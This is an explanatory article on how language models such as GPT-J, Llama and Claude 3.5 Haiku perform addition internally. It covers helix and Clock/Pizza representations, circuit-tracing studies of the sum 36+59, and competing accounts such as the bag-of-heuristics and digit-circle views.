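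The result for the equation is more puzzling. The answer is *a*, so GPT-J only has to copy a number from its input, yet the helix recovers only about 68% of the real vector's effect. GPT-J must also encode the number in some other way that it uses for copying, and PCA misses much of this too. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J uses the helix for addition and may use additional structure for other tasks. The helix therefore may not contain everything GPT-J uses to determine other properties of a number.

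### Adding angles

Numbers on circles are easy to add. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts three hours, the hour hand turns from 10 to 1, and nobody has to calculate 13 − 12. The same works on circles of any size. For 27 + 48, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 48 | Total | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 1, so the sum is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, the same as 0° | 0 |
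| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, the same as 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | 75 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that all three models use this method, called the Clock algorithm. The period-100 circle alone gives 75, but the circles with shorter periods tolerate larger errors in the angle. To tell 135 from 35, the model also needs the line, or perhaps the period-200 waves that Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed in what some GPT-J neurons add to the scores.

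A model could in principle add using the line alone, but this worked poorly in a test with GPT-J's own vectors. The test was to add the positions of two numbers along a line that fitted the numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997) and take the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Very small errors in the positions were enough to make the answer wrong.

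A network does not store an angle in degrees, however. It stores a cosine and a sine, and it has to produce the cosine and sine of the sum from those of the two numbers. The formulas come from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

Here *a* and *b* are the two angles. On the period-10 circle, 27 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 48 is at (0.31, −0.95). The cosine of *a* + *b* is (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95), which is −1, and the sine is 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, the position of 5.

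Every term in these formulas multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other. A network can easily add its inputs, but an ordinary MLP layer has no equally direct way to multiply them. Much of the debate about the Clock is over whether and how networks do this multiplication.

### Where the Clock came from

Researchers first described the algorithm in networks far smaller than GPT-J. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained single-layer transformers to add modulo 113. A network trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers soon memorised them but failed on the rest. It began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This late jump in accuracy is known as grokking, and the researchers wanted to find out what the network had learned in the meantime.

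It had placed the numbers on circles. Five frequencies mattered, and on the circle for frequency *k* each step from one number to the next covers *k*/113 of a full turn, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. Since 113 is prime, these circles don't correspond to remainders on division by smaller numbers, as the circles in GPT-J do. To score a candidate answer *c*, the network adds up

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

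over the five values of *k*. All five waves peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

The trigonometric formula is visible in the network's MLP output. Along the direction that the output layer uses for the cosine at frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 times the product of the cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the sines. The formula requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. Interventions on the final scores also support this account, since removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. This is about as complete an account as exists for any trained network, but the network had only one layer and was trained on one task.

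### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the Clock and found that a network can do the same task differently. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention that weighted all positions equally. The fixed-attention model therefore could not multiply the two numbers in its attention layer.

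The second network also puts numbers on circles, but it starts by averaging the two points instead of adding their angles. For 27 and 48 on a period-10 circle, the average of (−0.31, −0.95) and (0.31, −0.95) is (0, −0.95), which lies straight below the centre, at 270°. Doubling that angle gives 540°, the same direction as 180°, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. For 1 + 4, which also ends in 5, the average lies straight above the centre, at 90°, and doubling that also gives 180°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza. To treat opposite slices alike, the network needs something like an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can compute easily.

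The method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other. On a period-10 circle, the average of 2 and 7 is the centre of the disc, and so is the average of 3 and 8, although one sum ends in 9 and the other in 1. The two algorithms therefore predict different scores for a candidate answer *c*. With *w* for the angle of one step:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

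The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre, so a Pizza network's scores should separate the right answer from the wrong ones less clearly when the two numbers are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

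*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) disputes that these are separate algorithms and describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if two numbers have no common factor, the remainders on division by each determine the remainder on division by their product. For example, an odd multiple of 5 must end in 5. In a trained network, each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. Groups on different circles overlap, and with enough circles the correct answer gets the highest total across them.

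In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. In both, the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc, the shape that averaging produces. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. This is consistent with the measurements by Nanda and colleagues, who found the trigonometric products in the output of the MLP layer, because a network could take averages as input and still output a properly rotated sum.

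*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the idea to modular multiplication, reporting that small transformers learn to multiply by turning the problem into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so one can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which leaves remainder 1, just as 2 × 4 = 8 does. Earlier researchers had seen no clear pattern because the waves run along the exponents, and they had looked along the ordinary number line.

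### The circuit in GPT-J

GPT-J was not specially trained to add, and its addition circuit is spread over many layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that every stage of the circuit works on helices. GPT-J forms a helix for each number at that number's position, and attention heads copy both helices to the "=" position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible next tokens.

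The best evidence that models store the sum on a helix comes from the "=" position. At some layers, a vector rebuilt from the nine-parameter helix(*a* + *b*) restored the answer better than the 27 strongest principal components of the actual vector did.

They classified the attention heads by checking which helix could replace each head's output and whether the head affected the scores directly or through later layers. Of the 20 most important heads, 11 deliver the helices of the two numbers and 5 pass the helix of the sum to the output. The other 4, in layers 15 to 18, handle all three helices. They are the only important heads that could help create the sum, so most of that work must happen in the MLP layers. Eleven of the 28 MLP layers are enough to produce 95% of their combined effect. Up to layer 18, helix(*a* + *b*) describes the MLP layers' outputs increasingly well, and most of their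 influence passes through later layers. From layer 19 on, more of that influence affects the scores directly.

The study then goes down to single neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's MLP neurons, 4,587 of them, are enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the rest are fixed at their average values. The input to each of these neurons, before the neuron transforms it, rises and falls with the two numbers and with their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled it as

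*N*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *c*ₜ *t* + Σ *c*ₜ,ₜ′ cos(2π(*t* − *d*ₜ,ₜ′)/*T*)

where *t* stands in turn for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, and *T* for 2, 5, 10 and 100. (The double subscript means that each combination of *t* and *T* has its own height *c* and shift *d*.) That makes 27 fitted values per neuron. Putting the modelled inputs in place of the real ones kept about 75% of the performance. In layers 14 to 18 the neurons depend mainly on the terms for *a* and *b*, and in later layers mainly on those for *a* + *b*, which fits the proposed division of work.

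The circuit may also explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. If GPT-J were forgetting to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of this. They suspect the final stage. The scores have a strong period of 10, so 65 and 85 score almost as high as 75, and a general slope in favour of smaller numbers would explain why the low errors are more common. A carry problem remains plausible for models that write long sums digit by digit, such as Qwen3-4B, but GPT-J produces these answers as a single token.

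### The missing multiplication

In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 receive helices for 27 and 48 and produce one for 75, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suppose that the layers use the trigonometric formulas for adding angles, but they did not find the products of sines and cosines that those formulas require.

After taking the average, a Pizza network also ends up with the cosine and sine of the sum, multiplied by a factor that depends on *a* − *b*. A helix for the sum in GPT-J is therefore compatible with either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods working side by side. It seems safest to say that GPT-J adds with circles, but nobody yet knows exactly how it combines them.

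The account is weaker still in Llama 3.1 8B. The helix works well for the input numbers, but the helix of the sum restores less of the answer than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the reason is Llama's gated MLP layers, in which each neuron computes two quantities from its input and multiplies them. This multiplication is the operation the trigonometric formulas require. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in which each side of the multiplication responds to a different one of the two numbers when the question is about months, days or hours. In plain sums, both sides respond to both numbers, so the match with the formulas is incomplete.

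### Later tests of the shape

Two studies from November 2026 examine how much the circles explain. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes four months after June, with offsets of up to 95 months. The model answered 36.3% of them correctly. They then trained it to bring its internal vectors at layer 18 closer to perfect circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, without telling it whether its answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, close to the 71.9% achieved by ordinary training on the correct answers.

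A further test complicates this apparently strong support for the circles. Todd and colleagues inserted the positions on the improved circles into the original model, leaving the rest of its vectors unchanged. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They recovered most of the improvement when they inserted the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Training towards cleaner circles had evidently changed something else as well, and the original Llama's mistakes did not come only from untidy circles.

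In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied the same three models as Kantamneni and Tegmark. They collected vectors at the "=" position for sums and products that the models got right, and compared several candidate shapes for each of 108 quantities, such as the last digit of the answer or the carry. In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was either a torus, which combines two circles of different periods, or a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes as the number grows. They regard this as a refinement of the helix. The only helices they tested had a single circle, so the study does not directly test the helix with four circles.

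They also tested whether a shape belongs to a quantity or comes from a related one. In 23 × 17, for instance, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle for the last digit might be part of the model's record of 21. They removed the directions of the related quantities and counted a shape as a quantity's own only if the evidence for it then grew stronger. By this strict rule, 81% of 1,330 shapes were inherited from related quantities, so a circle labelled "last digit" may not be a separate record of the last digit. Inherited shapes still affected the output about as often as the others. Intervening only on the directions of the shape, of which there were at most five, had about 61% of the effect of intervening on everything the probe had found.

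All these results concern numbers that fit in one token. Gemma 2 9B reads every digit as a separate token, so, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out, it must need extra steps to put a number together. Long sums may also involve other shapes. In Qwen3-4B's last layer, Wen and colleagues found ten clusters of vectors, one for each digit the model can write next, with separate strands in each cluster for a carry of 0, 1 or 2. If a column adds up to 11, the vector lies in the cluster for 1 when the carry from the right is 0, for 2 when it is 1, and for 3 when it is 2. Vectors in the last layer would cluster by the next digit anyway, so this finding doesn't show whether Qwen3-4B uses circles in earlier layers.

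## How can one pathway estimate a sum while another finds its last digit?

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step at which GPT-J combines two numbers. Researchers at Anthropic looked for that step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, without assuming that it represents numbers on circles. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLP layers using simpler parts, then traced how those parts influenced one another on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and works through this sum. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), returns to the sum and examines Haiku's own explanation of how it got the answer.

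The researchers found that one chain of features, the magnitude pathway, estimates that the sum is near 92, while another, the last-digit pathway, determines that it ends in 5. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar combination of approximation and classification in GPT-2-XL, but this study also shows the intermediate steps.

### A stand-in for the MLP layers

An MLP layer is made of neurons, each of which responds to certain inputs by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several of them.

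A cross-layer transcoder replaces the neurons with a much larger number of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average 235 of them are active at each token. The features of one layer read the residual stream there, *x*, and their activations are

*a* = JumpReLU(*W*enc · *x*)

where *W*enc is a matrix learned in training. JumpReLU passes a value on if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Each feature can then contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer, which is why the transcoder is called cross-layer. The imitation of layer *L*'s output adds up the contributions of all features up to that layer:

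*ŷ*(*L*) = Σ *W*dec(*k* → *L*) · *a*(*k*), summed over layers *k* from 1 to *L*

Training reduces the squared difference between *ŷ* and the real MLP output, and also penalises active features. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any token, so a person can look through the few active ones.

An attribution graph describes what these features do on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the real run, and add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the original. The resulting network gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt. The only non-linear steps left in it are the features' own thresholds, so the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

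influence of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

The input to a feature is the sum of all the influences on it. In the graph, the nodes are features, token embeddings, error terms and possible outputs, and the arrows are influences. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

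### Pictures of a feature

Researchers usually label a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active, which is error-prone. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues instead ran Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded how active each feature was at the "=" token. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid with one number on each axis, which they call an operand plot. For sums in this range, the plot completely describes what the feature responds to.

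All pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal of the grid, so a feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a broad diagonal band, and one for "the sum ends in 5" appears as thin diagonal lines ten apart. A feature for "one of the numbers is near 59" appears as a vertical or horizontal band. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as a lattice of dots, which covers 200 of the 10,000 cells if either number can come first.

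Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook this last feature for "the sum ends in 5" because they had looked only at text passages, where the next number did end in 5. The plot rules this out, because a feature for all sums ending in 5 would also respond to 22+33, and this one does not.

### From 36 and 59 to 95

Lindsey and colleagues' simplified version of the graph runs as follows, with the labels rounded as they give them:

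| Stage | Magnitude pathway | Last-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | Roughly how large each number is | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Preparing to add | "Add something near 57" | "Add something ending in 9" |
| Combining | "About 36 plus about 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Describing the sum | "Near 92" | "Ends in 5" |

The two pathways then jointly activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and they also directly raise the score of the token 95. The labels in the magnitude pathway don't add up exactly (36 plus 60 is 96) because each label gives only the rough centre of the range of numbers its feature responds to.

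*Circuit Tracing* describes three pathways: one for the sum's rough size, one for its last digit, and one of intermediate precision. It also describes features for the exact numbers in the question. Haiku therefore uses more information than the two-column table shows.

The features in the "combining" row are called lookup-table features. Each responds to one combination of inputs and passes on the matching property of the sum, like an entry in an addition table. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have.

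A network of this kind needs such an intermediate step. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly receives one contribution from the first number and another from the second:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*) + constant

It follows that

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature is active whenever *f* is above zero, and we want it to be active for every sum equal to 5. Then both terms on the left must be positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would also respond to 1+3 or to 2+4, neither of which is 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

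A feature for a single combination doesn't have this problem. It could receive one unit of input if a number ends in 6 and one unit if a number ends in 9, with a threshold of 1.5, so that it is active only when both are present. A later "ends in 5" feature can then combine the five pairs of digits whose sum ends in 5: 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 6+9 and 7+8. Ameisen and colleagues checked the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt, and found that "ends in 5" features do receive input from features for 6+9, 7+8 and similar pairs, so the structure is not specific to 36+59.

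This may be how Haiku combines two numbers without multiplying sines and cosines, since a threshold can detect that two things are present together. Nobody has shown that GPT-J does the same. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found are broadly compatible with the Clock algorithm and amount to high-precision and low-precision versions of it. But some important features in Haiku respond to numbers that begin with 9 or with 95, and periodic waves do not describe these features well.

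### Why two rough answers give an exact one

Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart: 75, 85, 95, 105. If the sum ends in 5 and is near 92, then 95 is 3 away and 85 is 7 away, so the answer is 95. In general, if *e* is the estimate of the sum and *d* is its last digit, the nearest number with the right ending is

*d* + 10 × round((*e* − *d*)/10)

For *e* = 92 and *d* = 5, the value in the bracket is 8.7, which rounds to 9 and gives 95. The rule gives the right sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate is off by between 5 and 15, the answer is wrong by 10.

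A model does not round, however. It gives each candidate a score, and the correct answer loses its lead gradually as the estimate gets worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the magnitude pathway's support for each number follows a bell curve around the estimate with a standard deviation of 3, and that the last-digit pathway excludes everything that doesn't end in 5. The odds of 95 against 85 would then be:

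| Estimate | Error | Distance to 95 | Distance to 85 | Odds of 95 against 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 10 | about 260 to 1 |
| 92 | 3 | 3 | 7 | about 9 to 1 |
| 91 | 4 | 4 | 6 | about 3 to 1 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 5 | even |
| 89 | 6 | 6 | 4 | about 1 to 3 |

So the last two or three units of error matter most. In this example, an estimate of 92 still gives the right answer, but the model would not be very confident in that answer.

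Haiku got all 10,000 of these sums right, so either its size estimates are always good enough or its more precise features make up for the bad ones. Ameisen and colleagues also traced an 18-layer research model, which got 98.6% right. It has the same families of addition features, but they are less precise, and the researchers suggest this may be why it makes mistakes.

Schoolchildren learn to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry 1 to the tens. Neither pathway in the graph has a feature for the carry. The last-digit pathway keeps only the 5 from 15. The magnitude pathway doesn't need a carry because it estimates the whole sum, including the units' contribution.

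When the two pathways combine, the carry reappears as the choice between 85 and 95. The tens digits alone can't settle this, because a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98. The magnitude pathway must therefore also represent the units roughly, well enough to place 36 above the middle of the thirties and 59 close to 60. If its error on each number is less than 2.5, its estimate of the sum is off by less than 5, and the choice is correct.

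### Suppressing one pathway at a time

The graph describes the imitation network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues intervened on groups of features in Haiku itself. They set each group to the negative of its normal value instead of just switching it off, because the transcoder captures only part of each mechanism and milder changes often have little effect on the output. In this line of work, the researchers chose the labels and groups before they measured the effects.

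Suppressing the feature for the last digit of either input number weakened the rest of the last-digit pathway, including the features for "6 plus 9", "ends in 5" and "ends in 95". The magnitude pathway stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of the inputs weakened the magnitude pathway but not the last-digit pathway, so the two can evidently work separately.

The changes in Haiku's answer are more informative. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9, as if Haiku had used the remaining last digit twice. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give an answer ending in 2, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the particular digits. But both answers are in the nineties, as expected if the magnitude pathway was still working.

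An estimate of "near 92" also can't fully explain the size of the answer, 98, because 88 ends in 8 too and is closer to 92 (4 away rather than 6). Either the real estimate was above 93, or other features, perhaps those for numbers beginning with 9, helped keep the tens digit at 9.

Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 plus 9 instead spread Haiku's probability over a range of about 5 numbers. This is what we would expect if the size estimate still worked but the last digit was missing. The range is narrower than the gap of 10 between possible answers with the same last digit. Suppressing the later feature for "ends in 95" spread the probability over a wider range.

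A lookup feature can affect the answer directly, by raising the scores of all numbers that end in 5, or indirectly, through the features for the sum. Lindsey and colleagues compared these two routes in a journal citation, where the same 6-plus-9 feature is active because Haiku has to work out a year. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but the indirect effect was strong enough to change the prediction.

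Some of these confirmations are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, which nearly guarantees that a feature's direct effect on the next feature in the graph will match the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues say that such effects come "for free". The real tests are the indirect effects further along and the final answer, so the change from 95 to 98 is better evidence than the weakening of a neighbouring feature.

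### Asking the model how it added

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3+5+1=9). They also traced how Haiku produced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the different wording had not made it switch to the schoolbook method.

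Haiku's explanation therefore did not describe the computation that the researchers had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, which describe how people add. It learned to add in a single pass because training adjusted its weights until its answers were right, and no text describes the method that resulted.

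This does not show that Haiku was lying, because lying would require it to have known how it really got the answer. People are often in a similar position. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, notes that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. Haiku's account was partly right, since the last-digit pathway does add 6 and 9 and keep the 5. It was wrong about the carry and the separate addition of the tens.

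The comparison also depends on how complete the graph is. The graph would omit any carry feature that the transcoder failed to capture, so not finding one is weaker evidence than finding the two pathways. Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, whereas a model that writes out the carrying steps first may really be adding the way it describes.

### Limits of the method

The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it missed roughly a fifth of the variation in the MLP outputs. The figure for the 18-layer model was about 11.5%. Without error terms to correct it, the imitation of the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts, although the test set excluded easy ones.

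In the graph, the missing part appears as error nodes. These can influence other nodes, but nothing leads into them, so tracing causes back stops when it reaches one. For 36+59, the remaining features were enough to identify the pathways. But for a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

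The graph shows that information about 36 and 59 reached the "=" token, but because it treats attention patterns as fixed, it also leaves out why the attention heads attended to those positions. This probably matters little for a short sum, where most of the interesting work happens after the numbers arrive. It matters a great deal for a multiple-choice question, where the graph shows that Haiku chose option B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified B as correct. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extends the graphs to cover attention, though many questions about such circuits remain open.

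Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could reach the right outputs by different steps than the original model. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in its imitation, mostly using the 18-layer model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. They agreed less with each further layer, so the graph is more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains.

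Because the transcoder works across layers, its graph inevitably differs somewhat from the model's computation. If the model strengthens the same signal in seven consecutive layers, the transcoder may represent this as one feature in the first of them. The graph is then easier to read but leaves out steps the model performed.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Addition is probably among the easiest cases, because researchers can check every feature against all 10,000 sums.

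### Replications and disputes

Outsiders can't inspect Haiku, so independent work has used open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions of the method. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested it on a circuit that other researchers had already described, which GPT-2 uses to judge whether one number is greater than another. Goodfire considers the method validated for discovering structure, but saw hints that a transcoder may divide a mechanism differently from the way the model does.

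In the closest replication for addition, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder, so they needed no error nodes. For each possible last digit, they looked for neurons whose estimated influence on the output was high for sums ending in that digit and low for the others. They scored each neuron on how well its influence separated the two groups, where 0.5 means no separation, 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means perfect separation with the influence reversed.

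Arora and colleagues found at least one neuron scoring above 0.9 or below 0.1 for each of the ten possible last digits, and the best one for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999. Neurons for the tens digit were plentiful but noisier, and they suspect that these neurons actually respond to the approximate size of the sum. This agrees well with the last stage of Haiku's two pathways, "near 92" and "ends in 5". But they did not test for lookup features, because they searched only for properties of the sum and not for pairs of input digits. Their scores are also estimates of influence, not results of interventions.

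*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) instead describes Llama 3 8B as having a separate circuit for each digit position and no rough estimate of the whole sum. The average circuit includes 60.3% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers. By contrast, when Feucht and colleagues switched off all but 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on sums fell only from 95% to 86%. They may have missed neurons with longer periods, which would carry information about size.

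These 28 neurons later served as a test of transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question whether many of a transcoder's features correspond to anything in the model. In 13 open transcoders, they found that a minority of features closely match a single neuron, but that these account for about half of the activity in the later layers of many models. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random start, the features that matched neurons usually reappeared, and most of the others did not.

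For addition, they took a transcoder for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B and picked out the 87 features that write to the same directions as the 28 neurons:

| What they removed | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that closely match a neuron | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 poorly matched features are probably training artefacts, but removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, which is hard to explain if the 24 do nothing. The 24 may carry a weaker copy of the same information that only matters once the main features are gone.

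It is also unclear how far the criticism applies to Haiku. These transcoders each cover a single layer, while Haiku's covers all of them. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, transcoders with JumpReLU, the threshold function Anthropic used, had about 67,000 features that reappeared in a second training run, but only about 13,000 features matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for the rest. The 6-plus-9 feature affects Haiku's answers, so it is not a mere artefact, but it could still be one of several ways to divide up the same computation. Anthropic could test this by training Haiku's transcoder again and checking whether the feature reappears.

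## Are these circuits an algorithm, a collection of heuristics, or decimal digits?

Haiku's features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" resemble rules of thumb a person might use to check a sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead describe addition in GPT-J as rotating circles by the appropriate angle. Other researchers think that models add with a large collection of separate rules, that they store each decimal digit separately, or that they place numbers along a single scale. Some of these descriptions fit the same neurons equally well, but others make different predictions.

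### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that matter most when Llama 3 8B answers prompts such as "226−68=". They used all four basic operations on numbers from 0 to 300, kept only prompts whose answers fit in one token, and repeated their main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In the upper half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers when the others were fixed at their average values.

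They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and sorted the patterns by eye into five types:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An input number or the result lies in an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | An input number or the result has a certain remainder | Result divisible by 5 |
| Pattern | An input number or the result has certain decimal digits | Tens digit of the result is 6 |
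| Identical operands | The two input numbers are equal | 68−68 |
| Multi-result (division only) | The result belongs to a small, unrelated set | 4, 5 or 7 |

Remainders modulo 10 and 100 count as patterns here, because they are simply the last one or two digits.

A program then matched neurons to rules. For each neuron and rule, it compared the prompts that the rule covers with an equal number of prompts on which the neuron contributed most. If the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron counted as implementing the rule, and one neuron could match several rules. The program labelled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Some of these labels may be coincidences, because the program could choose from many ranges, remainders and digit patterns. Nikankin and colleagues set the threshold at 60% after estimating by hand how many matches were false.

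Nikankin and colleagues describe how language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorising answers and carrying out an algorithm. In their account, no single neuron finds the answer to 226−68. One neuron slightly raises the score of every number between 150 and 180, others do the same for even numbers or numbers ending in 8, and 158 ends up with the highest score.

In one of two tests of this account, they set all the neurons of one rule to zero. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that met the rule's condition, and by less on other prompts. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several rules supporting each answer, though they also found that many neurons fail to respond to some of the prompts their rule covers.

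In the second test, they worked out which rules applied to a given prompt and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even at the earliest training checkpoint they tested.

The second result is less informative than it looks because neurons whose rules do not apply to a prompt are mostly inactive on it, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. The test confirms that the labels predict which neurons are active and that those neurons affect the model's output. A different description of the same neurons, for example as waves, could also pass this test.

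The explanation of wrong answers is also fairly weak. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more neurons matched the prompts it got wrong, contrary to their idea that too few rules might apply to those prompts. However, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer when the model was wrong. This might explain why the model doesn't choose the right answer, but it doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give.

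### One circle for each digit

The digit account predicts which wrong answers are likely. Levy and Geva proposed it to explain why Llama 3 8B's errors in long sums usually affect a single digit. They found a similar pattern when the model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It chose wrongly 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared the numbers by size should make far fewer errors when the hundreds differ than when the units differ.

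Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral. They trained a separate probe for each digit position. The probe is a linear map from the model's vector to a plane, and training pushes the digit *d* towards the point

(cos 2π*d*/10, sin 2π*d*/10)

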